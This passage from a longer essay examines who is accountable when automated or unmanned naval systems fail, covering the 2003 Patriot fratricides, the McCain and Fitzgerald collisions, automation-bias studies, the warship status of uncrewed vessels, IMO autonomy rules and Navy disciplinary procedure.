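### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an Army air-defence missile, so the Navy's rule did not cover the officers in charge of it. But they faced the same problem as a captain, because the software classified a target and people had seconds to decide whether to accept the classification.

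On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted a very broad definition of one. The battery queried the jet's identification equipment and got no reply. Britain's board of inquiry found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and taught them little about false alarms, and they had no access to the wider air picture because their communications equipment had not arrived. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

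Ten days later another battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot flying from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. This time the software was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the first accident, the batteries kept their launchers in stand-by as a safeguard. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

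A 2005 review of the Patriot's record by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This reliance on automation made some sense against a barrage of ballistic missiles, but Iraq fired few of them, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody.

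The Army does not seem to have publicly punished the commander of either battery. The British board attributed the Tornado's loss mainly to the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the battery's procedures and the identification equipment.

### Who was steering the McCain?

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, was on the bridge. He saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control the engines at the same time, so he ordered another sailor to take the throttles at the next console. While making the change on the touchscreens, the crew also transferred the steering. The helmsman's wheel no longer controlled the ship's steering, and he announced that he had lost it.

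The steering was working. The screens showed which console had control, but nobody on the bridge worked it out in time. When the crew tried to slow down, only one of the two propeller shafts slowed at first, because they had not linked the throttles. The difference pushed the ship further left towards the tanker Alnic MC. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten of the McCain's sailors died.

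Sanchez was awake and in the right place, and he had spotted a real problem and acted on it. The bridge team had a little time to recover and could have taken the steering back by touching a screen, but they did not accurately understand what the machine was doing. The NTSB found that the steering was in a backup mode that let a sailor at one console take control without agreement from the sailor at the other. It mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures.

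The Navy removed Sanchez from command, and in May 2018 he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty at a court-martial. The Navy also decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. On watch it can look like calm efficiency. The operator approves recommendations quickly, doesn't compare the screen with the view from the window, and assumes that all is well because no alarm has sounded. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado are a fairly clear example, though they had little other information.

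Sailors who trust a machine too little silence its alarms, repeat its calculations by hand while another ship gets closer, or keep an automatic mode switched off because it once gave trouble. ProPublica reported in 2019 that the McCain's crew distrusted their new steering system and often ran it in backup mode to avoid its computer assistance. If so, their caution contributed to the accident, because backup mode allowed steering control to move to another console by mistake.

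The Vincennes crew made both mistakes within a few minutes. They believed the "F-14" label on one screen and ignored the altitude on another screen of the same system. They accepted whatever fitted the attack they were expecting, which Fogarty's medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment", and do not seem to have had a settled opinion of Aegis. Experience had encouraged them to expect an attack. In the month before the shooting, only two of the 150 radio challenges US ships in the Gulf made to aircraft were to airliners.

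A captain will probably learn more from looking at when sailors disagree with the machine than from asking them whether they trust it. If a watch team accepts 200 recommendations in a row, the machine may be excellent or the team may have stopped checking. The captain can find out by having someone insert ten false contacts during a drill and counting how many the team catches. If the team rejects 40 recommendations and 35 of them turn out to have been right, the team trusts the machine too little.

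### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some participants saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on people's confidence in their own ability, the difficulty of the task, and whether the researchers had described the system as thoroughly tested.

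If the same pattern holds in the Navy, a short introductory course on a new weapon could make sailors worse at supervising it, because they would learn enough to be impressed by it but not enough to be suspicious of it. How the Navy describes its testing would also matter, because an operator who hears that a weapon is "highly tested" may still not know whether it was tested in waters like the ones the ship is in.

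*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments with more than 500 participants in total. Participants looked at briefly displayed images, judged whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave a second assessment, which was actually random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

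It is reasonable to change an uncertain answer after hearing from an adviser who seems competent, and the participants could not easily tell that the robot was guessing. An operator at sea might have the same difficulty. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Holbrook's results support them, since each participant approved every simulated shot and this did little to stop the robot's mistakes.

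Training and experience don't remove the problem. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published a study of professional airline pilots in a simulator. A false warning message indicated an engine fire, while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who encountered it shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that wasn't there.

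The Vincennes investigation contains a similar case. One supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet and six miles away just before the missiles hit. The tapes show that it did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the hit, as it fell into the sea.

An experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick offers some support for the Navy's strict rule. Students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer bad recommendations than the others. This fits the argument that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. But the students who had to answer were watching the screen themselves. On a ship the captain must answer too and is often somewhere else, so the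 effect depends on the captain passing that expectation on to the watch.

### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments put anybody in danger, and any civilians that participants wrongly shot were simulated. Rogers believed that waiting a few more seconds might kill his crew. The experiments can't show whether that kind of fear would make people check less because they feel rushed, or make them distrust a machine that might get them killed.

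These studies also tend to require many decisions in an hour. A ship's watch may spend months on routine contacts before making one decision that matters, while short of sleep and dealing with several other problems. If operators grow less attentive over a long deployment, a short session will underestimate the problem. It could also overestimate it, because sailors who use a system every day learn how it behaves, while members of the public answering questions online don't have that chance.

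The largest difference is probably that most participants work alone. On the Vincennes, the false report passed from a sailor to the air-warfare officer and then to the captain, and sounded more certain at each step. An experiment with one person at a screen can't reproduce that, or the awkwardness of telling a captain during a battle that the target may be an airliner.

Studying whole crews would help. Fogarty recommended something similar in 1988: live missile exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes, near others that simulate an attack. The crew would have to decide which ones to leave alone.

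## Commanding vessels with nobody aboard

The captain of the Vincennes was in the same room as the sailors reading the screens, but the people who supervise an unmanned vessel may be on another ship or in an office on another continent. They know only what its sensors send them. The vessel has no captain or officer of the deck aboard, and although somebody still has to be in charge of it, it isn't always obvious who.

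### What makes a ship a warship

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the main treaty on the use of the oceans, gives the usual definition of a warship. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has never joined the convention, but Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024) write in *The Warship's Remote Operator* that states now generally accept this definition as customary law.

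Being classed as a warship matters because a warship has sovereign immunity in peacetime, so other states may not board or seize it. In wartime it may attack the enemy, lay mines, enforce a blockade and search other ships. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized a small American underwater drone off the Philippines. The Pentagon insisted that the drone had sovereign immunity, and China returned it five days after taking it.

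The U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) sets out the US position that a warship's commanding officer and crew do not have to be on board. The 2017 edition had described unmanned vessels only as "sovereign immune craft". The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains that an unmanned vessel can now be a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". The Chief of Naval Operations decides which vessels qualify.

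The opposing reading takes "manned by a crew" literally, to mean people on the ship. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Chinese think tank SCSPI, contrasts the wording of Article 29 with the Handbook and calls the Handbook's reading the "most egregious" American attempt to make international law on its own. Other critics would give unmanned craft a separate legal category. If a drone counts as a vessel, it must follow rules written for vessels, such as showing the proper lights at night, and designers might shape their craft to avoid being classed as vessels.

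Cheema and Sarandinaki, two Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, answer that the wording goes back to Hague Convention VII of 1907, on turning merchant ships into warships. Its drafters wanted armed ships to be under state control and military discipline. They were not trying to guarantee that people were aboard, and in 1907 they had no reason to consider ships without crews.

That argument works well for a vessel whose remote operators are sailors, because the Navy can court-martial them as easily in California as at sea. It is weaker for a vessel that has lost its radio link and is steering itself, because no crew then controls it. A writer for CIMSEC quotes the view that a commander need not make every decision and can be at some distance from the action. That view helps to show that such a vessel is under command, but hardly shows that it is manned.

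Some unmanned boats are easier to think of as weapons than as vessels. On 13 July 2026, US Central Command confirmed that three Corsairs, small boats built by Saronic, had hit the port at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base in one-way attacks. Janes reports that this was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. A torpedo has no captain, and a boat that destroys itself on arrival could reasonably be treated the same way. The officer who ordered the launch would then be accountable for it.

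A commanding officer's responsibility under Article 0802 covers the whole command, whether or not its boats count as warships. The dispute over warship status under Article 29 therefore doesn't change who is responsible to the Navy. That status determines what a vessel may do to other states and what they may do to it.

### Ranger and Mariner

In late 2023 the Navy sent four prototype vessels, Ranger, Mariner, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, to the western Pacific for several months to find out how best to control them. They made port calls in Japan, Guam and Australia. According to Cheema and Sarandinaki, operators worked both from an Unmanned Operations Center at Port Hueneme, California, and from another Navy ship in the region.

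Ranger and Mariner each carried civilians with orders to watch the autonomous systems and not interfere "unless absolutely necessary". According to at least two accounts, a civilian master mariner was on each bridge. A master mariner holds the highest merchant qualification and can captain a merchant ship of any size. News reports also described a large red button that stopped the ship and within seconds returned manual control to the person aboard.

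If the civilian was the captain, the ship was probably an auxiliary. Auxiliaries are state vessels, usually under civilian masters, that supply and support the fleet. They have sovereign immunity in peacetime but may not carry out attacks. If a naval officer commanded the ship from elsewhere, it could be a warship. The button makes it harder to argue that the ship was a warship, because a civilian could take control from the officer at any moment.

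The division of labour could also cause an accident. Suppose Mariner is approaching an unlit fishing boat at night. The civilian on the bridge can barely see it, while the officer in California sees only a faint radar contact. The civilian has orders not to interfere unless absolutely necessary, so waits to see whether the software will turn the ship. The officer assumes that anyone on the bridge would press the button if there were real danger. If Mariner hits the boat, each will have had a fairly good reason to leave the decision to the other.

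The Navy's drydock rules, which specify exactly when responsibility passes, offer a model for unmanned vessels. A similar rule might say that the remote officer has charge until the civilian presses the button, and gets it back only after both have confirmed the return by radio. Without such a rule, an unmanned vessel with both a Military Sealift Command master and a naval commander could have two people with an "absolute" duty for it.

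Cheema and Sarandinaki conclude that the remote operator is responsible however weak the operator's control has become. They reason that a ship does not navigate unsafely or kill by itself, because people decided to build it, set its limits and launch it for a purpose. This is true, but it applies to designers, officials and senior officers as much as to the operator. Their better answer, given elsewhere, is that the master of a fully autonomous vessel is whoever the state appoints. Naval responsibility is similar because it goes with the post. The Navy therefore has to appoint the commander clearly and before the voyage. It also must not confuse the commander with the sailor at the console, whose job is closer to that of a helmsman or an officer of the deck.

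### The merchant master ashore

Merchant shipping has the same problem, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has gone further towards settling it. It distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers are aboard and run the ship with some automated help.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers are aboard.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, and nobody is aboard.
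4. The ship is fully autonomous.

Ranger and Mariner don't fit neatly into this scale, because they had people aboard while the Navy tested software meant for ships that don't.

In April 2023, an International Maritime Organization working group agreed that every ship should have a human master responsible for it, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master does not have to be aboard and may be responsible for several unmanned ships at once, but should always have the means to intervene.

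The IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore.

States will now try out the code. Work on a mandatory version should continue in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The details may well change before then. Friedman's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) assessed the code a month after its adoption but relied on an advanced draft because the final text was not public.

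The code doesn't bind the Navy, but Navy captains will meet ships that follow it. A watch officer who radios a cargo ship to ask how it will maneuver may soon be speaking to a master in an office, who may also be looking after several other ships.

The IMO's approach, like the Navy's, keeps one human responsible while other people or software do the work. But the working group also wanted the master always to be able to intervene, so that the master would have enough power to meet that responsibility. Article 0802 has no such condition, so a Navy commander remains responsible for an unmanned vessel even while the link to it is down.

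### Who commands and who buys

In autumn 2026 the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt left San Diego with the unmanned vessel Seahawk among her escorts. No unmanned vessel too large to stow on a ship had deployed with a carrier group before, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. Seahawk is 42 metres long. She was unarmed when the Navy received her in 2021, and the Navy has not said what she carries now. Her manufacturer, Leidos, says operators can switch to other communications paths if the main link fails, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*. No public account seems to name the officer who commands her.

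Smaller unmanned craft usually come under a squadron or a task force. A squadron's commander is responsible for both its sailors and its boats. The Navy set up one such unit, Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 3, in May 2024, according to *Meet the Navy's newest sea drone squadron* (Ziezulewicz, 2024). *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026* (Keenan, 2026) describes sailors from an unmanned surface vessel division helping NATO allies practice defending against unmanned boats like the division's own. Task Force 59, based in Bahrain, uses unmanned craft in the Fifth Fleet's operations.

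Many of the sailors who do this work belong to the robotics warfare rating, an enlisted specialty the Navy created in early 2024. A rating is an occupation and does not put a sailor in command. The new rating may still help the American legal argument, because the US interprets Article 29 as counting these sailors as the vessel's crew.

The squadrons come under Surface Development Group One and a type commander, the admiral who keeps the surface force trained and maintained. Someone else may direct a mission. In autumn 2025, air and surface drones launched from USS Cooperstown sank the retired frigate USS Simpson in an exercise. Operations centres ashore coordinated the attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026). If a drone had hit a yacht, investigators would have had to question both the captain who launched it and the officers ashore who directed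 it.

Admiral Caudle has proposed a new post that might simplify this. The Navy currently groups unmanned craft by where they operate, so underwater drones belong to the submarine force and flying ones to the aviators. In February 2026 he suggested a robotic and autonomous systems commander who would direct all of them, perhaps starting on the staff of a carrier strike group. Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* quotes him comparing the role to a joint task force commander "just for these systems alone". He told reporters the idea was only about two weeks old, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy exploring options to solve its 'unmanned dilemma'*.

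A strike group already has commanders for air defence and other kinds of warfare, who can direct several ships. Each of those ships also has a captain, who can object that an order would run the ship aground. An unmanned vessel has nobody in that position, so the Navy would have to decide whether the new commander or a subordinate officer would serve as its captain.

Two other new organisations have similar names but do not command drones in the fleet. The Navy established the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia on 24 September 2026, according to Seapower's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026). Rear Admiral Melvin Smith commands the centre, whose staff test equipment and develop tactics. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center* reports that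 he is not taking over the fleet's existing unmanned units.

The other is the portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems, a post the Navy created on 5 August 2026. Christopher Miller, the acting manager, is in charge of requirements, budgets, technical standards and buying. In the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), officials promise "clear accountability" after scattered offices had diluted it for years. They mean accountability for delivering equipment. Miller's predecessor in charge of buying these systems, Rebecca Gassler, lasted eight months, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again*.

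Miller's office can influence whether a vessel has a reliable radio link and an easy way to stop it, but a squadron commander is accountable if the vessel hits something. Captains of crewed ships also depend on equipment that other people bought, but their crews can often make up for a bad purchase, for instance by steering from another compartment when the bridge controls fail. A squadron commander ashore may have nobody to send when an uncrewed vessel's equipment fails.

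In April 2026, Gassler and Trinque told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy was exploring arrangements in which companies would operate the vessels and might also own them (*Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*). A company's employees are not normally under military discipline, so a vessel they operated would have trouble meeting Article 29 even on the American reading. The Navy could restrict it to auxiliary work, such as carrying supplies, or put a naval crew in charge before using it for anything else.

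### Two accidents off California

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor for a Navy test when the unmanned boat's engine started. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not tell reporters whether it came from a person or a fault, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The team stopped to review safety and added new procedures.

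A few weeks later, an unmanned boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second unmanned boat hit its side at speed, flew over the deck and landed in the water. Nobody was aboard either boat, and there were no reports of injuries. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the drifting boat as a Saronic Corsair and the other as a craft from BlackSea Technologies.

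A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both cases involved a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software. The unit did not explain the pause, and L3Harris defended the safety of its product.

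The Navy does not seem to have publicly disciplined anyone for either accident. It did remove Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the office that buys unmanned vessels, but The Maritime Executive dates this to May 2025, before the first accident. The Navy said it had lost confidence in him after its inspector general upheld a complaint. (He is not the Rear Admiral Smith who commands the new centre.)

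It would be unfair to make too much of this, because the Navy runs trials partly to find faults before they matter, and nobody was badly hurt. Still, it contrasts sharply with an older accident. When a malfunctioning target drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville in November 2013, the Navy's report recommended administrative action against her captain and three crew members for not doing enough to stop it, according to Claims Journal (2014).

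Investigators knew to start with the Chancellorsville's captain. In the 2025 trials, by contrast, one company had built the boat, another had supplied software, and government teams were running the test. Pausing a contract may be sensible, but it doesn't require anyone to explain what happened. If a sailor had started the engine by hand, the Navy could have questioned that sailor. It should also be able to get an explanation when a machine starts the engine, if the records show who or what sent the command and an officer is responsible for finding out.

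### Protection without a crew

Protecting the crew is one of the two reasons Pyle gives for the duties of command. An unmanned vessel has no crew to protect, which is much of its appeal. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said that underwater drones had cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz without exposing crews to Iranian attack. Caudle wants unmanned vessels to carry food and parts to other ships "without risking humans", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy considers new Warfighting Development Center for robotic and autonomous systems*.

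Gassler and Trinque told senators that the Navy can accept more risk with a medium unmanned vessel than with a crewed ship. That makes sense for mines and enemy missiles. It makes much less sense for collisions, because Seahawk weighs 145 tons and the people in a fishing boat it might hit have not agreed to take that risk. A commander who is used to treating a vessel as expendable could easily forget that the harm to others in a collision may matter more than the loss of the vessel.

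Recovery teams also need protection. Somebody has to tow a broken-down vessel home, and the June accident happened during a tow. Refuelling can also bring people close to the vessel. In September 2026 the Navy published pictures of the destroyer USS Chafee practising refuelling with Seahawk behind her. If Seahawk's engines fail in a storm, a captain may have to decide whether to send sailors across in a small boat to restart them. Saving a crew would justify a good deal of danger to the rescuers, much more than saving equipment would, even if the equipment is expensive or carries secrets. A captain should therefore be ready to let an uncrewed vessel sink.

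The duty to help people in distress may become stricter when a vessel has nobody aboard. Under Article 98 of the Law of the Sea Convention, states must require the master of a ship to help anyone found in danger of being lost at sea, as far as the master can do so without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. With no crew or passengers to endanger, only serious danger to the ship would remain as a reason not to help.

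Unmanned boats can already do some of this work. On 8 June 2026, an Army Apache helicopter came down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, and a 24-foot Corsair from Task Force 59 picked up both crew members. Small Wars Journal's *Meet the Drone Boat That Just Made Military History* (2026) describes this as the US military's first publicised wartime rescue of this kind. Operators sent and guided the boat, which found both people within two hours, according to Kantor's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas With No Crew* (2026). An unconscious swimmer would have been harder to rescue, because nobody was aboard to lift them out of the water.

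That rescue began with people who knew a helicopter was missing. A lookout on a destroyer might also notice a raft nobody had reported. An unmanned vessel could pass the same raft and record it on video while its supervisor was looking at another vessel. It is unclear whether anyone would then have "found" the people on the raft. A commander who takes the duty seriously would want software that flags possible survivors and someone with enough time to check what it flags.

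### Ten vessels and one supervisor

A supervisor's available time depends mainly on how many vessels he or she is watching. Suppose one supervisor has ten vessels. Each needs help twice an hour, perhaps because it can't classify a contact or has encountered a fishing net, and each intervention takes two minutes. That is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 minutes of work an hour. If the calls arrive at random, the supervisor will already be busy for about two in three of them.

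If the supervisor deals with calls in the order they arrive and each intervention takes two minutes, the average wait in minutes is *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the supervisor's time that is already taken.

| Vessels | Minutes busy in each hour | Chance that a new call finds the supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 in 3 | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 40 | 2 in 3 | 2 minutes |
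| 12 | 48 | 4 in 5 | 4 minutes |
| 14 | 56 | 14 in 15 | 14 minutes |
| 15 | 60 | No spare time | Keeps growing |

Going from 10 vessels to 14 adds 40% to the supervisor's work but makes a vessel's average wait for attention seven times as long. With 15, the supervisor has no spare time and can never catch up after a busy spell. Even with 10, the average wait is two minutes, in which two ships closing at 30 knots get a mile closer.

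Real calls would often be more bunched together than random ones. If all ten vessels enter the same fog bank or an enemy jams their satellite navigation, they may all call at once, and the last will wait 18 minutes. The calls also cover only the problems that the vessels detect. The supervisor has 20 minutes an hour to look for other problems, or two minutes per vessel. Someone that busy has a strong incentive to accept whatever the machine suggests, which makes automation bias worse.

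The IMO's working group wanted a master always to be able to intervene, yet accepted that one master might be in charge of several ships. A master with ten vessels as demanding as these could not always intervene when needed. The Navy will face the same problem soon, since it hopes to have 36 medium unmanned vessels by the end of September 2027. Better software would help. If each vessel needed intervention only once every two hours, ten of them would take up ten minutes of the master's time per hour.

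The Navy could also let two supervisors share 20 vessels. Either could answer a new call, so it would have to wait only when both were busy, which would be about half the time. But neither would know any of the vessels as well, and each might assume that the other was watching the one in trouble. It may be safer to assign each supervisor ten of the vessels and let them help each other when asked, even though some calls would wait longer.

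A captain who puts an exhausted officer on watch answers for that choice as well as for what the officer does. The same should apply to a commander who gives one sailor 15 vessels to oversee. A commander can recognize an impossible workload before the vessels sail, unlike a flaw in the software.

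## Holding a captain to account for a subordinate's mistake

When a Navy ship hits something, the captain's superiors must investigate and then decide what to do about the captain. Article 0802 lists no penalties, so the choice between reassignment to a desk job and a criminal trial depends mostly on what the captain personally did or neglected to do.

### Reports and investigations

A ship reports a serious accident by radio or telephone within minutes and sends a written message soon after. The Navy then usually runs two investigations. A safety investigation looks for causes so that other ships can avoid them. Its witnesses can speak in confidence, and the Navy may not use what they say to discipline anyone. The other investigation, under the Manual of the Judge Advocate General, collects evidence that the Navy can use for discipline or in a lawsuit.

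The officer running this second investigation gathers logs, recordings and statements, then writes findings of fact, opinions and recommendations. The report goes up the chain of command, and each senior officer who receives it can disagree in writing. After the worst accidents the Navy may convene a court of inquiry, in which at least three officers hear sworn testimony. The court cannot convict anyone, but officers whose conduct is in question can have a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses.

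Before questioning a suspect, an investigator must name the suspected offence and explain the right to stay silent. That right is hard to reconcile with the idea that accountability means explaining what happened. A captain who expects only to lose the job can speak frankly, but one who may go to prison has good reason to say nothing until the trial.

### From losing the job to standing trial

Relief for loss of confidence is the least formal of the main outcomes, and officially it isn't a punishment. A senior officer who no longer trusts a captain with the command can remove him or her without proof of an offence. The captain keeps the same rank and normally moves to a staff job, but will probably never command again.

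A letter of censure from the Secretary of the Navy is a public reprimand. According to USNI News' *Navy Set to Drop All Criminal Charges Against Fitzgerald CO, Junior Officer* (2019), such letters shame the recipient but carry no legal weight. The Secretary can censure people the Navy can no longer fire. After a fire wrecked USS Bonhomme Richard in 2020, the U.S. Navy announced that the Secretary had censured a retired vice admiral who led the Pacific surface force when the ship burned. The U.S. Navy's *Secretarial Letter of Censure* (2023) went to a retired rear admiral over fuel spills that contaminated the water supply at Pearl Harbor.

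Nonjudicial punishment is a disciplinary hearing before a superior. Sailors call the hearing a "mast". An admiral who finds an officer guilty can reprimand the officer, take part of their pay or restrict their movements. The admiral only has to think the officer is more likely guilty than not, and the result is not a criminal conviction. Most service members can refuse the hearing and demand a court-martial, but those attached to a ship cannot.

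A court-martial is a criminal trial. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a general court-martial, the highest kind, can sentence an officer to prison and dismissal from the Navy.

One accident can lead to several of these. A mast does not rule out a later court-martial for a serious offence based on the same conduct. A board of inquiry, usually of three officers, can also decide whether an officer may stay in the Navy.

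### What the prosecutor has to prove

To convict someone of dereliction of duty, the prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. Honest inability is a defence, and the Manual for Courts-Martial gives the example of a recruit who tries hard at rifle practice and still fails to qualify. The maximum sentence is higher if the dereliction results in a death.

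Improper hazarding of a vessel means putting a ship in danger of loss or damage, or allowing someone else to, either wilfully or through negligence. The ship need not be damaged. A captain can commit this offence by going to bed without taking precautions against a danger that a careful captain would have foreseen.

Negligent homicide requires proof that the accused's act or failure to act caused a death, that the killing was unlawful, and that the accused was at least simply negligent. The conduct must also have harmed good order and discipline or discredited the armed forces. Simple negligence means taking less care than a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same circumstances. Most American states require more than simple negligence to treat a careless death as a homicide, as does military law when the charge is involuntary manslaughter.

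The Court of Military Appeals defended the lower standard in *United States v. Kick*, the 1979 decision that Pyle quotes, by arguing that service members routinely handle things that can kill bystanders. The argument is easiest to accept for the person holding the gun or steering the ship. If the captain was in bed, the prosecutor still has to show that the captain did something careless, such as leaving an unfit officer in charge, and that it helped cause the death.

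A court-martial cannot convict a captain of these offences merely because a subordinate was negligent. The Navy applied a similar distinction after a gun turret explosion killed 47 sailors aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Navy judged the captain on his policies and his oversight of the whole ship, and his subordinates on their assigned duties.

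### How seven sailors died on the Fitzgerald

USS Fitzgerald left Yokosuka, Japan, late in the morning of 16 June 2017. The crew loaded ammunition, operated helicopters until after nine in the evening, then worked with small boats until about eleven. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020) reports that the officer of the deck, Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock, had been up since four in the morning and had taken an hour's nap before her watch began at ten that night. The sailor operating the night-vision camera kept falling asleep, so his supervisor made him stand.

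The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, had been in command for about five weeks, after more than a year as the ship's executive officer. He went to his cabin at about eleven. His new executive officer left the bridge half an hour later, although he considered Coppock below average and overconfident and did not trust her. He had not told Benson this. He later said that he had trusted Benson's judgement of her more than his own, and that he had been tired and thinking about the next morning's drills.

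The ship then had to cross the busy shipping routes into Tokyo Bay. Earlier in the watch, according to The Diplomat (2017), Coppock had crossed ahead of three ships at less than three miles, one of them at 650 yards, and had not reported them to the captain, though his orders required it.

Just after one o'clock Coppock saw more ships to her right (starboard), including the container ship ACX Crystal. International collision rules required her to keep out of their way. Her assistant looked at the Crystal through binoculars and told her to slow down, but Coppock replied that this would make things worse. She considered turning right to pass behind the ships but worried about heading towards land, which was more than eight miles away. She neither slowed down nor turned right, and she did not call Benson.

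The combat information centre gave her little help. The sailors tracking nearby ships used a radar with a cluttered picture and did not switch to another that showed the traffic. Benson's orders required them to report close ships to the bridge, but the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Natalie Combs, did not make them comply. When the camera operator finally saw the Crystal, he was so shocked by its closeness that he froze for about eight seconds.

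About a minute before the collision, Coppock realised that the Fitzgerald would not get clear. She ordered a hard right turn, then cancelled it and ordered a hard left turn at full power. At 1:30 the Crystal's bow broke through the destroyer's side. Nobody on either bridge had sounded an alarm. Water poured into a compartment where sailors were sleeping, and seven of them died.

The impact also tore open Benson's cabin and trapped him inside. ProPublica reported that sailors broke down the door with a sledgehammer and a kettlebell. He reached the bridge but collapsed before he could give an order. He had a brain injury, and a helicopter took him to a hospital.

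The Crystal's watch officer could also have done more. He flashed a lamp at the destroyer but did not sound his horn, and he began to turn only about a minute before the collision.

### A punishment reopened

In August the Navy removed Benson, his executive officer and a third senior leader from the ship (WGBH, 2017). Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, commander of the Seventh Fleet, held the mast, and Benson received a letter of reprimand. ProPublica reported that Aucoin, who had spent two years asking for more sailors and a lighter schedule, took the state of the fleet into account, and that he shook Benson's hand and told him it was over.

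The McCain collision followed days later, and the Navy removed Aucoin from his own command that same week. In September it relieved two more of Benson's superiors: Rear Admiral Charles Williams, the task force commander, and Captain Jeffrey Bennett, the destroyer squadron commander. In January 2018 it relieved Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden, who was responsible for preparing surface ships for deployment. None of the four faced a court-martial.

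Members of Congress were angry, and Navy leaders appointed Admiral Frank Caldwell to review who deserved punishment. In January 2018 Caldwell charged Benson and three of his officers with offences including negligent homicide and hazarding a vessel.

| Officer | Role that night | What happened to the charges |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Coppock | Officer of the deck | Pleaded guilty to one count of dereliction in May 2018 |
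| Irian Woodley | Coordinated the tracking of nearby ships | Navy dropped all charges in June 2018, and a board of inquiry let him stay |
| Natalie Combs | Tactical action officer | Navy dropped the homicide charge in June 2018 and the rest in April 2019 |
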